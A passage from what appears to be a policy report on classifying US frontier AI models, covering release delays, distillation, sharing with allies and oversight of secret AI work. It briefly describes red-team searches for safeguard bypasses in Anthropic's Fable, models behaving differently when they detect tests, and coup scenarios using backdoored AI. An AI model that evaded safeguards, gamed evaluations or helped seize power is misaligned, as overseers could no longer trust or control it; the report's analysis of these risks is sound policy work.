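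If L, the delay before commercial release, is 12 months, the capability still stays secret for only seven. For the other five, a foreign company could offer an equally good model to anyone, while the American company couldn't sell its own. Secrecy might protect the particular method during those five months, but it would no longer keep the capability from rivals.

The analysis so far has held F fixed, which understates the proposal's benefit, because foreign companies learn from American products by training on their answers and seeing what is possible. Suppose each month of secrecy sets rivals back by a quarter of a month, so that F = 7 + L/4.

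| Lag before sale (L) | Does secrecy slow rivals? | Rivals catch up after (F) | Months of exclusive government use | Months when only rivals can sell | Company's lead when sales begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | No | 7 months | 4 | 0 | 3 months |
| 4 months | Yes | 8 months | 4 | 0 | 4 months |
| 12 months | No | 7 months | 7 | 5 | None |
| 12 months | Yes | 10 months | 10 | 2 | None |

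If rivals would need F₀ months to match a top model that wasn't secret, and each month of secrecy delays them by a further fraction *a* of a month, the model's commercial release can lag by up to F₀/(1 − *a*) months without rivals catching up first. With F₀ at seven, the longest lag is a little over nine months if *a* is a quarter and 14 months if *a* is a half.

As *a* approaches one, the government can keep the secret for as long as it likes, but a value of one would mean that rivals progressed only by copying. The value should be high if Chinese companies mostly steal or distil, and near zero if they mostly do their own research. The evidence on independent rediscovery suggests a lower value, though nobody has measured *a*. Officials might not know F either if foreign governments began to hide their best models.

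Anthropic's lag was about two months, from April to June, for most of what Mythos can do, but the lag for writing exploits had not ended by September. If Rosen and Covino's estimate is right and is counted from April, Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview around November or December 2026, whatever Anthropic did with its customers.

### What defenders can do with the time

The best argument for delaying commercial release is that it gives people time to repair software before attackers get the same tools. R&D World (2026) describes the first month of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for partners using its Mythos model. Mozilla used the model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.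 Across about 50 partners, Mythos flagged more than 10,000 serious flaws.

Anthropic also used the two months to improve its safeguards, though not enough to make them impossible to bypass. In the month before Fable's launch, it doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Outside testers then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a technique that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour and didn't find one. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test, and Amazon's researchers found their narrower technique within days of the release.

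This is good evidence for delaying some releases, but much weaker evidence for classifying the model during the delay. Mozilla and Cloudflare got access to the model under a commercial arrangement. If it had been classified, engineers without clearances would have had to wait for one, and the average wait for a Secret clearance would have used up most of a seven-month head start. Rosen and Covino also warn that limited access gives defenders an advantage only when agencies share information well enough for people to repair the flaws in time.

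### Lost revenue

A release lag hurts developers more than it would have a few years ago. According to R&D World, the median gap between one leading company's frontier releases was 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. At the 2026 pace, a six-month lag would put the company's newest public product nearly four releases behind its newest model.

The loss would be limited if the rule covered every American company equally. They would keep releasing models at the same pace, only six months later, and none would lose customers to an American rival because of the delay, but they could lose them to foreign companies. R&D World lists DeepSeek's V4-Pro at $0.87 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $30, about 34 times as much. American customers may pay the difference for several reasons, including trust and convenience, but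 model quality is surely one of them. If a six-month delay cut a seven-month lead to one month, it would be hard for American companies to keep charging so much more.

Government work could replace some of the income. RUSI suggests that companies may benefit from being named trusted partners, because the status helps them win contracts. Arnold wants public money for security, which he calls co-investment. But sales of the best models also help pay for training the next ones. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to cover such costs by appropriating trillions of dollars for chips and power. Without funding on a similar scale, a long delay before commercial release could slow American frontier AI development.

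### Distillation from the released model

A classified model that never answers the public has an advantage over Anthropic's approach, because it gives distillers nothing to train on. A foreign company that distils Fable can pick up much of Mythos's general ability, even if filters block its hacking skills. Anthropic keeps trying to make this harder. With Fable 5.1, it stopped new developer accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's thinking, which distillers had done to extract that thinking.

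The advantage lasts only until the commercial release, and the company might lose some of it sooner. Developers often train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. If the company made its public model that way, foreign developers could train their own models on the public model's answers and gain some of the classified model's ability. To prevent this, the company would have to train the public model separately, at extra cost, or sell one it had finished before the classified model existed.

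A lag also has less effect when rivals are close behind. If the company releases a model after six months and rivals would have matched it after seven, distilling it saves them at most a month. If they are two years behind, the same release could save them up to 18 months, so release helps rivals most when the company's lead is largest.

### What the public would know

Rosen and Covino cite an estimate that the performance of AI models doubles every four months. By that estimate, a 12-month lag would leave the public's best model behind the government's by a factor of eight. A hospital deciding how well to protect its network, or a voter deciding how much to worry about AI, would be judging by the older model.

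A similar gap already exists for models that companies still use only internally, and outside testing of those models is voluntary and uneven. Government reviews don't close the gap for the public, because neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results or name the companies that took part, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September.

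Anthropic announced Mythos Preview even though it had decided not to release the model, and the announcement prompted banks, software makers and governments to prepare. Officials could do the same for a classified model by publishing its overall scores and a plain description of the danger, though they would have to accept that foreign governments would read these too. If officials kept even the model's existence secret, the people who most needed the time before commercial release to prepare wouldn't know that it had started.

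### Pressure to extend the lag

An official may be blamed for an attack if she releases a model too early, but she is unlikely to be blamed for releasing it a year too late, because nobody can point to the patient who would have had a better drug. An intelligence agency that uses the model to break into foreign networks has a further reason to keep it secret, and the company may not object if it earns enough as the government's supplier. RUSI asks of tiered access in general who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what people who are denied access can do about it, and each of these questions is harder to answer when a tier is secret.

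Commercial incentives favor release. Anthropic had customers waiting and competitors close behind, and it found a way to release most of Mythos's abilities within about two months. It may have moved too fast, but it had a reason to keep asking whether the restriction was still necessary. A classification office usually has no such reason, which may help explain why KMS Fusion's field stayed secret for so long.

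Congress could set a short delay before commercial release in the statute and have it expire unless a senior official renewed it in writing. It could also allow the company to sell its classified model once a foreign model matched it in government tests. Officials could check this fairly easily for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. A rival's secret model would be harder to check, and an agency that wanted more time could say, without showing its evidence, that no foreign model was good enough yet.

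## Sharing classified AI with allies

If the United States classified a frontier model, it would have to decide which allies could have access to it. Companies, hospitals and government departments in Britain, Canada and Australia use the same US models as Americans do, and British government scientists test some of them before release. Each use or test would then count as disclosing classified information to foreigners and would need permission under rules written for weapons and intelligence reports.

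### How the United States releases secrets

Allied governments have no general right to American secrets, even if their staff hold security clearances. Under the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992), an official may share classified military information only if doing so brings the United States a clearly defined benefit. The official must come from the part of the department that originated the information, and may not share anything classified above the maximum level that national policy sets for the recipient's country. The recipient's government must vouch for each person who will see the information. To avoid giving allies false hopes, officials must get approval from someone with the right authority before making a proposal that could lead to disclosure.

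Most close allies have also signed a general security agreement with the United States. Each government promises to protect the other's secrets about as well as its own and not to pass them to a third country without consent. The agreement makes sharing possible but doesn't require it.

Markings on each document then show who may receive it. NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", means no foreigner may have the information unless the agency that produced it agrees, according to guidance from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies. "REL TO" precedes a list of countries that may have it. In a separate directive, ODNI tells agencies to use restrictive markings as little as possible and, when feasible, to put the releasable part of a report in a separate section. A report on a model's hacking skills could give allies the firewall setting that stops the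 attack and keep the names of the American networks that failed the test in a section marked NOFORN.

Intelligence agencies also distinguish between disclosing information and releasing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence* (2015) explains that releasing information means giving the recipient a copy to keep. The distinction matters more for a model than for a report, because a recipient with a copy of the weights can run the model.

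### The nuclear rules and Britain

Section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, lets the President authorise an exchange of nuclear weapons information with another country only if that country contributes substantially to mutual defence and the exchange poses no unreasonable risk. The country must also have "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons" and need the information to improve its weapons.

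Section 123 also requires a formal agreement in which the ally guarantees that it won't pass Restricted Data to unauthorised people, or beyond its own jurisdiction, without American consent. An agreement on weapons information then goes to Congress, which has 60 days of continuous session to block it by enacting a joint resolution, according to the U.S. Code's *International Activities*.

Congress added the "substantial progress" test in 1958 with Britain in mind. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb, and British scientists went to Los Alamos. A year later the two leaders agreed to continue the collaboration after the war. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most of the exchange and made no exception for Britain. The wartime agreements were secret, and few members of Congress knew about them when they voted.

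Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested the weapon in October 1952. Talks about renewing cooperation had made some progress, but in early 1950 the British arrested Klaus Fuchs for spying, which helped to end the talks. A new act in 1954 allowed the United States to share some information for defence planning, but not important information about weapon design.

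The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and Britain tested a hydrogen bomb the next month. President Eisenhower then persuaded Congress to relax the law. The amendments became law on 2 July 1958, and the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the following day. They began to exchange weapon designs, and Britain soon built its own version of an American warhead. In 2024 the two governments removed the need to renew the agreement every ten years.

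The 1946 act therefore slowed Britain down without stopping it, and Britain regained access to the secrets only after showing it could manage without them. If Congress copied the "substantial progress" test into an AI law, Britain would probably fail it. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the country isn't home to any major AI developers. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. A test based on how well an ally protects secrets would make more sense.

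An AI agreement would also have to cover whole classes of models in advance. American companies now release frontier models so often that a company might replace a model before Congress finished considering an agreement to share it.

### AUKUS and Five Eyes

Australia, Britain and the United States formed the AUKUS security partnership in 2021. Pillar I will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers joint work on other military technology, including AI, according to 24 Chasa's *Австралия, Великобритания и САЩ с общ проект за подводни дронове*, a Bulgarian summary of reports by Politico and the BBC.

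So far Pillar II has produced little that would help with sharing a classified frontier model. On 30 May 2026 the three governments announced its first signature project, which is to develop sensors, weapons and other equipment for undersea drones. They also promised to widen licence-free defence trade, according to The National Law Review's *AUKUS Announces Its First Pillar II Signature Project* (2026). An Australian engineer might therefore get American software that helps a drone recognise a mine. But removing the need for an export licence doesn't settle whether classified information can go abroad, and the announced project gives Australia no claim on a commercial company's model. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian defence think tank ASPI, argues that Pillar II will be judged on whether it delivers.

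Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership among the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. It grew out of an agreement on intercepted communications that Britain and the United States signed in March 1946, five months before the Atomic Energy Act cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. So a country can be America's closest intelligence partner and still not get American weapons technology. The partnership gives the NSA an established way to warn its British counterpart about a flaw that a model has found, but it doesn't entitle the British agency to the model.

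In September 2026, Britain and the United States announced a further, narrower partnership on AI and autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). Under it, a British defence taskforce and the Pentagon's AI office are to work on protecting critical infrastructure and on systems that both armed forces can use together.

### What an ally could do with each part

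| What the United States shares | What the ally could do | What the United States could still control |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards | Very little, apart from holding the ally to its promises |
| Hosted access | Ask questions and use the answers | Who uses the model, for what and for how long |
| Evaluation results | Repair its own systems and prepare for attacks | How much detail to include |
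| Training recipe | Build its own models, including later ones, if it has the chips | Very little |

An allied intelligence agency would probably prefer to have the weights, because it could then ask about its own secrets without Americans seeing the questions. But a second country's data centre would give thieves another target. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects security officials to raise this objection even to private companies that want to run models in outside data centres. If the agency fine-tuned the model on its own files, the new weights would contain both countries' secrets, and neither could share them with a third country without the other's consent.

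Hosted access fits existing practice better than giving an ally the weights. The Department of Defense directive normally requires foreign tests of classified American equipment to take place at an American site or under other strict American control. An ally can test a single item under its own control only if several conditions are met, including that the United States would approve the item for sale to that country. By that standard, British testers could have a copy of a classified model's weights only if the United States was willing to let Britain have the model anyway. Hosted access would let them run their tests while the weights stayed in America, though the Americans could read their questions and end the access at any time.

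Evaluation results would be the easiest to share, since agencies already exchange warnings of this kind. However, an ally that gets only the results has to trust the American tests.

A training recipe is the hardest thing to fit into US rules for selling military equipment to allies. Those rules distinguish between the information needed to operate, maintain and manufacture equipment, and they limit manufacturing data to what the buyer needs to produce a specific approved item. A recipe is hard to limit this way because the same methods help to produce later models. An ally with few chips might also get less immediate use from a recipe than from hosted access.

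### An allied citizen at an American laboratory

A British researcher who had worked at an AI company in San Francisco for ten years would lose access to her team's methods, including any she had invented, if the US government classified them and marked them NOFORN.

Even if the methods were marked as releasable to Britain, a British researcher who had spent ten years abroad would still need formal authorisation. The British government would normally have to vouch for her, though it might know little about her. Her colleagues from other countries would have different limits. At meetings with several nationalities present, a Pentagon directive restricts disclosure to the lowest level that all of the countries may receive, so a team with members from six countries might be able to discuss very little.

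A British researcher who had worked on classified AI in the United States could go home and work for a British laboratory. The British physicist William Penney took what he had learned at Los Alamos back to Britain, and the American government would find it just as hard to stop her from doing the same.

### What the June order did to allied users

The June 2026 export order against Anthropic made no exception for allies, so a bank in London was under the same restriction as a Chinese military laboratory. Under classification, officials could have made an exception by marking the models as releasable to Britain and Canada. Anthropic turned the models off for Americans too, so allied customers at first lost no more than anyone else.

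Allied governments objected more to how easily they could lose access than to the weeks they lost. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, points out that there was no warning or transition period, and that both American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. British citizens were nonetheless barred from using it three days after launch. Rostoum concludes that allied governments that build their operations on American models are exposed to a policy they can't influence.

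A company's promise to resist such an order may offer little protection. RUSI notes that Microsoft told European customers in 2025 that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but obeyed it the same evening.

### British testing and the unpublished framework

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many American models before release, but it has no legal power to demand them and depends on the companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American officials had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI,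 Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico). AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release but had not received Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had given only to American organisations.

The administration soon dropped the request. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release,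 Reversing Trump Policy*.

AISI has had useful access since then. On 1 December it published tests in which GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards turned off, broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The reversal didn't settle whether the unpublished American review framework limits sharing with foreign governments. Conner still considered that an open question the day after Narayan's announcement. Outsiders can't tell whether Britain now has an exemption or the framework never mentioned foreign testers.

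At present, a company can decide to let AISI test a model, and the White House can only try to persuade it not to. If the model were classified, the company would need the US government's permission to allow the test, and AISI would also need that permission to publish its findings.

### Closer allies or other suppliers

People who favour sharing secrets with a few allies can cite Britain's 1958 nuclear agreement with the United States. Britain later bought American missiles for its submarines and came to rely on American help to maintain its nuclear force. The agreement also limited what Britain could tell France about nuclear weapons. An ally with good access to a classified American model might likewise guard it carefully and see less need to pay for a rival model. This works only if the ally believes the access will last, and the events of June and September 2026 gave Britain reasons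 to doubt it.

RUSI expects American restrictions to make other countries try harder to build their own models. Companies including BAE Systems and Babcock plan to design what they call Britain's first "fully sovereign" frontier model, and the European Commission has proposed more support for European AI. In October the British government announced another £120 million for AISI and said it wanted to build more critical technology at home, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In November Britain and Norway agreed to explore joint work on computing, military AI and model testing, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

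Not all of this is a reaction to American policy. According to LawAI, Germany decided on 8 June, four days before the export order, to set up its own AI security institute. Planning a frontier model also costs much less than building one. Britain was able to build an atomic bomb with its own scientists and factories, but a British frontier model would probably run on American chips, which Washington could also restrict.

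Allies can more easily buy models elsewhere. War on the Rocks argues that each unpredictable interruption in access pushes foreign developers and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, which Washington can't switch off. But China may restrict its best models too. Its commerce ministry has discussed export bans on them with technology companies, according to a column in Business Standard. A NATO defence ministry is unlikely to put a Chinese model on a classified network, whereas a bank or start-up might well use one. The United States would therefore probably lose commercial customers in allied countries well before it lost military partners.

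Denying allies access to classified models could also weaken American controls on advanced chips, which would matter more than lost sales. Those controls depend on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of the equipment that chip factories need. Both governments have restricted sales of this equipment to China, at some cost to their own companies. They would have less reason to keep the restrictions if they couldn't use the models that the restrictions help protect.

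## Oversight of AI development conducted in secret

When a company sells a model openly, customers, rivals, academics and journalists can find faults in it. If the government classified the model, that work would fall to a few officials, judges and members of Congress with access to secrets. They have real powers, but secrecy limits what each of them can do.

### Who can examine a secret programme

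| Overseer | Main power | Limit that secrecy imposes |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Demand information and cut off money | Members may have to hear secrets without their usual staff, and can't freely tell the public |
| Inspectors general | Audit an agency from inside and read its records | The defence secretary and some other agency heads can stop an inquiry on security grounds, though they must explain this to Congress |
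| Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) | Inspect how agencies classify information and order them to declassify it | An agency can appeal to the President, and can admit only ISOO's director to its most sensitive programmes |
| Government Accountability Office | Audit spending and results for Congress | It can't sue for records on activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence |
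| Courts | Decide whether the government broke the law | Someone must know enough to sue, and the government can withhold evidence as a state secret |
| Whistleblowers | Take a complaint to an inspector general or to Congress | They can't lawfully give classified details to the press |

The limits are tightest in a special access programme, where even people with Top Secret clearances need separate approval. The Pentagon must report on these programmes to the defence committees every year, and normally has to notify them 30 days before starting a new one. But the defence secretary can leave especially sensitive details out of the report and give them only to each committee's chair and senior minority member. If the programme were training a frontier model, those few politicians might have to judge whether its safety tests were adequate without an expert to consult.

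Inspectors general are closer to the work but easier to remove. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. The Information Security Oversight Office has a narrower role. It checks whether agencies classify information properly, so it could find that a document about a training run was correctly marked Secret without considering whether the training run was safe.

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosing it would harm national security. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), began when a bomber crashed while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it, though no judge had read it. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and revealed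 little, if anything, about the secret equipment. If a classified AI system killed someone at a contractor's laboratory, the family could likewise be denied evidence about the cause.

An employee who sees something wrong can lawfully report it only through certain channels. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets intelligence staff and contractors take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, but the definition excludes differences of opinion about public policy. If an engineer thought her team had trained a dangerous model but couldn't point to a broken rule, officials might treat her complaint as a policy disagreement. If the agency revoked her clearance, she would have trouble getting a court to review its reasons because of the *Egan* decision.

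### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress has tried much stronger oversight of a secret technology. In 1946 it set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, to supervise the new Atomic Energy Commission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, the committee could write legislation and had exclusive access to the information behind its highly secretive deliberations. It had a statutory right to be "fully and currently informed" of everything the commission did. The Service thought the committee used that right with a vigour that arguably had no equivalent in today's Congress.

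This sometimes worked very well. In late 1960 several members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, who later recalled seeing a foreign air force's planes loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by one young American soldier. The committee took its concerns to President Kennedy, who in 1962 ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. Journalists could hardly have found this problem, because they couldn't have inspected the planes.

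But the Joint Committee also wanted more bombs and reactors. It pressed for the hydrogen bomb and became one of the nuclear industry's main supporters in Washington. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977 and gave ordinary committees the right to be fully informed.

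Despite its access, the committee did not expose the human radiation experiments. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to study how the body absorbs and excretes it, apparently without telling most of them what it was. In March 1947, officials reclassified a report on some of these patients. According to the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments*, they did so to avoid a "devastating lawsuit" and bad publicity, not to keep information from a foreign power.

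The commission soon made this a general policy. In a 1947 memo, quoted in Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994), it ordered staff to classify as secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Some information came out in the 1970s and 1980s, but the experiments became a national scandal only in 1993, when an Albuquerque newspaper identified several of the patients.

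President Clinton then appointed an advisory committee to investigate. In conclusions published by the Department of Energy, the committee found that after about 1950, the government had very rarely classified the existence of radiation research on people. Concerns other than national security still influenced its decisions about secrecy, however. The American Institute of Physics reported that the committee recommended compensation for people whose participation the government had hidden to avoid liability or embarrassment.

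It isn't clear how much the Joint Committee knew about the plutonium injections. The committee was entitled to be told about them, but it was mainly interested in weapons and reactors, and members couldn't ask for a medical report they had never heard of. A secret AI laboratory could hide an embarrassing accident in the same way, especially one that would frighten the politicians who funded the laboratory. The current classification order forbids officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment, but someone has to see the document to know whether they have broken that rule.

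### Ashley Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thinks AI will make secret agencies even harder to oversee. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she describes national security decisions as one black box, because classification hides them from the public, and many AI systems as another, because even their programmers generally can't tell why a system reached a particular answer. An overseer who can see the classified material may still be unable to explain a decision that relied on AI.

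Suppose the air force bombs a building because analysts think it holds weapons, but it is a school. Congressional staff with clearances could ask the analysts what evidence they had and why it convinced them. If a model had selected the building, the staff might get every image it had processed and still not know why it selected that building. The officers who relied on the model might not know either. Deeks thinks that secrecy encourages carelessness and groupthink, which outsiders with other views help to correct. She doesn't assume that the officers acted in bad faith.

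Deeks wants Congress to regulate high-risk national security AI through a statute modelled on the covert action statute, and to consider a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with a permanent expert staff. Patel (2025) reviews her book in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, and agrees with much of the diagnosis but sees practical problems with these remedies. Laws that require the executive to notify Congress are designed for separate events, such as military strikes. An AI system that helps run a battlefield may operate all day, so Congress would have to decide which of its outputs were worth reporting. Training a model raises the same problem, since it can take months and produce many intermediate versions.

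Deeks writes mainly about agencies that use AI, and her argument is somewhat weaker for the laboratories that build it. A tester with security clearance can give a model the same task a thousand times and change one detail to see whether the answer changes, which is impossible with an officer who planned a failed raid. This testing has limits because models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. An overseer with full access and good technical staff could still learn quite a lot, although secrecy would make those staff harder to find.

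### Exclusive access and the seizure of power

Some writers worry more about the people who control a secret project than about mistakes made in it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a company executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to a powerful system the company hasn't released. A traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or warn somebody. If AI could do their work, a much smaller group might succeed.

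*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that if a country won a race to superintelligence, whoever controlled the system could override the country's political and military authorities in what the paper calls a "snap coup". The controller might not be the government, since an engineer or a hacker could have hidden a back door in the system. The paper also cites *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who imagine one person taking power with the help of millions of superintelligent systems.

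Classification could make such a plot easier. Fewer people would know what the system could do, compartments would separate colleagues who might otherwise compare suspicions, and anyone who warned the public could go to prison.

The danger depends on systems far more capable than any the public knows about, so it is a weak objection to classifying today's models. A private company can already keep a powerful model to itself, and a secrecy law might help if it gave several government bodies a right to see what the company was doing. The law would be much more worrying if it gave one office control over both the model and who could know about it.

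The Stimson Center argues that restrictions on powerful models already concentrate control in a few companies and agencies, and that officials can use safety measures to punish a company that displeases them. It notes that the government's tougher approach to Anthropic's models came soon after the company's quarrel with the Pentagon, though the timing doesn't prove that the quarrel caused it.

### Dividing control

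People who favour secrecy can answer some of these objections by proposing divided control, as in the early nuclear system. From 1947 the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept custody of the bombs, while the military had the aircraft to drop them. Over the 1950s, presidents moved most of the stockpile into military custody, partly because the division would have caused delays in a war.

A classified AI project could divide control in a similar way. One agency might hold the weights, another might have to approve any large use of the model, and an inspector reporting to Congress might keep the records of what people asked the model to do. This would make a secret seizure of power much harder. It would also slow urgent work, so officials would probably press for exceptions, as they did with the bomb.

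The company that built the model could be another check. Deeks hopes that technology companies will restrain the government, but Patel doubts they will because these companies have pushed so hard for national security agencies to use AI. Anthropic has since refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, which is a good example in support of Deeks's view. But Anthropic lost government business as a result, and other companies were willing to supply the Pentagon.

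### The 2024 memorandum and NSPM-11

Most existing rules for national security AI come from the executive branch itself. In October 2024, President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25. It required agencies to list their "high impact" AI systems every year, roughly those whose output could seriously affect rights, safety or national security. Agencies also had to appoint chief AI officers, set up governance boards and ensure that whistleblower protections covered problems with AI.

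The public could see some of this material, but not the most useful parts. The framework for implementing the memorandum had to be public as far as feasible, but the inventories went to agency heads and the national security adviser. Patel points out that there was no provision for publishing them, though she thinks agencies could have released unclassified summaries. The memorandum also had a classified annex.

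On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its guidance and replaced the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping AI use consistent with civil liberties, and forbids unlawful surveillance. It gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy with reporting requirements, but didn't require them to publish it. It doesn't mention inspectors general or whistleblowers, and creates no duty to report to Congress. Other oversight laws still apply, and neither memorandum gave outsiders a right to sue.

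NSPM-11 also provided for a classified annex within 90 days. Its contents weren't public when The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reported on the memorandum, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the annex would add safeguards or exceptions.

The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. This is a reasonable precaution against losing a tool in the middle of an operation, but it would also weaken developers as a check on the government, because they could not switch off a model that officials were misusing. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can make exceptions for up to a year, and have to report them only to two of the President's assistants.

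Former officials disagree about how much Trump's national security AI memorandum changes. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon under Biden, finds more continuity than change. He welcomes the emphasis on human responsibility but asks whether anyone trusts this White House to follow it. In the same piece, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to write the main limits into law so that the executive doesn't set them alone. EPIC is more critical in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), saying the memorandum only "pays lip service" to rights.

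Both memoranda govern what agencies do with AI, including systems that contractors supply. If Congress passed a secrecy act for private AI and a company developed a classified model that no agency used, the memoranda would do little to regulate how the company trained or tested it. Congress would have to include training and testing requirements in the act itself.

### What the public learned from the Fable dispute

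In June 2026, the public learned a good deal about the weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5, though much less from the government than from the company. Within about three weeks, people could read both sides' accounts of the dispute, Lutnick's letter, and Anthropic's outline of the technique and comparison with weaker models.

Congress also benefited from the dispute being public. The Congressional Research Service suggested in July that members might consider how the action against Anthropic would affect companies' willingness to comply with the administration's voluntary review scheme, and any member could discuss that question with constituents.

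If the government had classified Fable before anyone tested it, Amazon's researchers would have needed clearances to look for the flaw. They could have told officials about it, but Anthropic would have needed permission to publish its reply. An inspector general might still have asked why the government restricted Fable but not weaker models with the same ability, but the outside experts who could best judge Anthropic's reply wouldn't have seen it.

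Some information would still get out. Senator Warner's claim about Mythos and the government's classified systems became public because he made it at a hearing. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say there. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers aloud at a subcommittee meeting. A member who disclosed a secret about AI this way could still lose a committee seat, and the public would learn only what that member knew and chose to reveal.

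Under the present system, Anthropic decided what to publish about Fable, and its comparison with weaker models supported its side of the dispute. An inspector with a security clearance and a legal right to see the training records and internal test results could have learned more than any outside reader did. Congress could give inspectors that right and still leave the company free to publish its own account.

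## Voluntary review and self-censorship as alternatives

People can withhold dangerous knowledge without a secrecy law. Physicists, cryptographers and flu researchers have tried it, and the physicists had the most success. AI companies now do something similar, partly by choice and partly because the government asks them to.

### The physicists who stopped publishing

In February 1939, soon after German chemists had shown that neutrons can split uranium atoms, Leo Szilard began asking physicists in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on the subject. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, most Americans and British were willing. Journal editors agreed to accept papers but delay publishing them, so that authors could later prove they had made a discovery first. But Szilard couldn't reach an agreement with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, and the plan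 failed. That April, Joliot's group published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom released, which suggested to physicists everywhere that a chain reaction was possible.

Szilard kept trying, and in February 1940 he withheld a paper of his own. That April, an admiral at a meeting of the government's uranium committee suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, because the government would do nothing. In June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on fission before publication. It sent sensitive papers to a small group of researchers and promised to publish them later with their original dates.

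Most American physicists complied. Louis Turner of Princeton, for example, withheld a paper on making plutonium, a possible bomb material. But shortly afterwards, scientists at Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium, which gave readers a clue to the same idea, and the British protested through their embassy.

The main success was keeping the graphite measurement from German scientists, whose own measurement was wrong. How much this mattered is uncertain. The historian Mark Walker has argued that German army scientists learned that purer graphite might work but thought heavy water would be cheaper.

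### Cryptographers and the NSA

After the 1978 secrecy orders on private encryption inventions, the NSA wanted a less hostile way to deal with academics. The American Council on Education, which represents colleges and universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group. In February 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes. If an author objected, a committee of five could give advice, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. The author would still be free to publish. George Davida, a member of the group who had received one of the 1978 orders, dissented.

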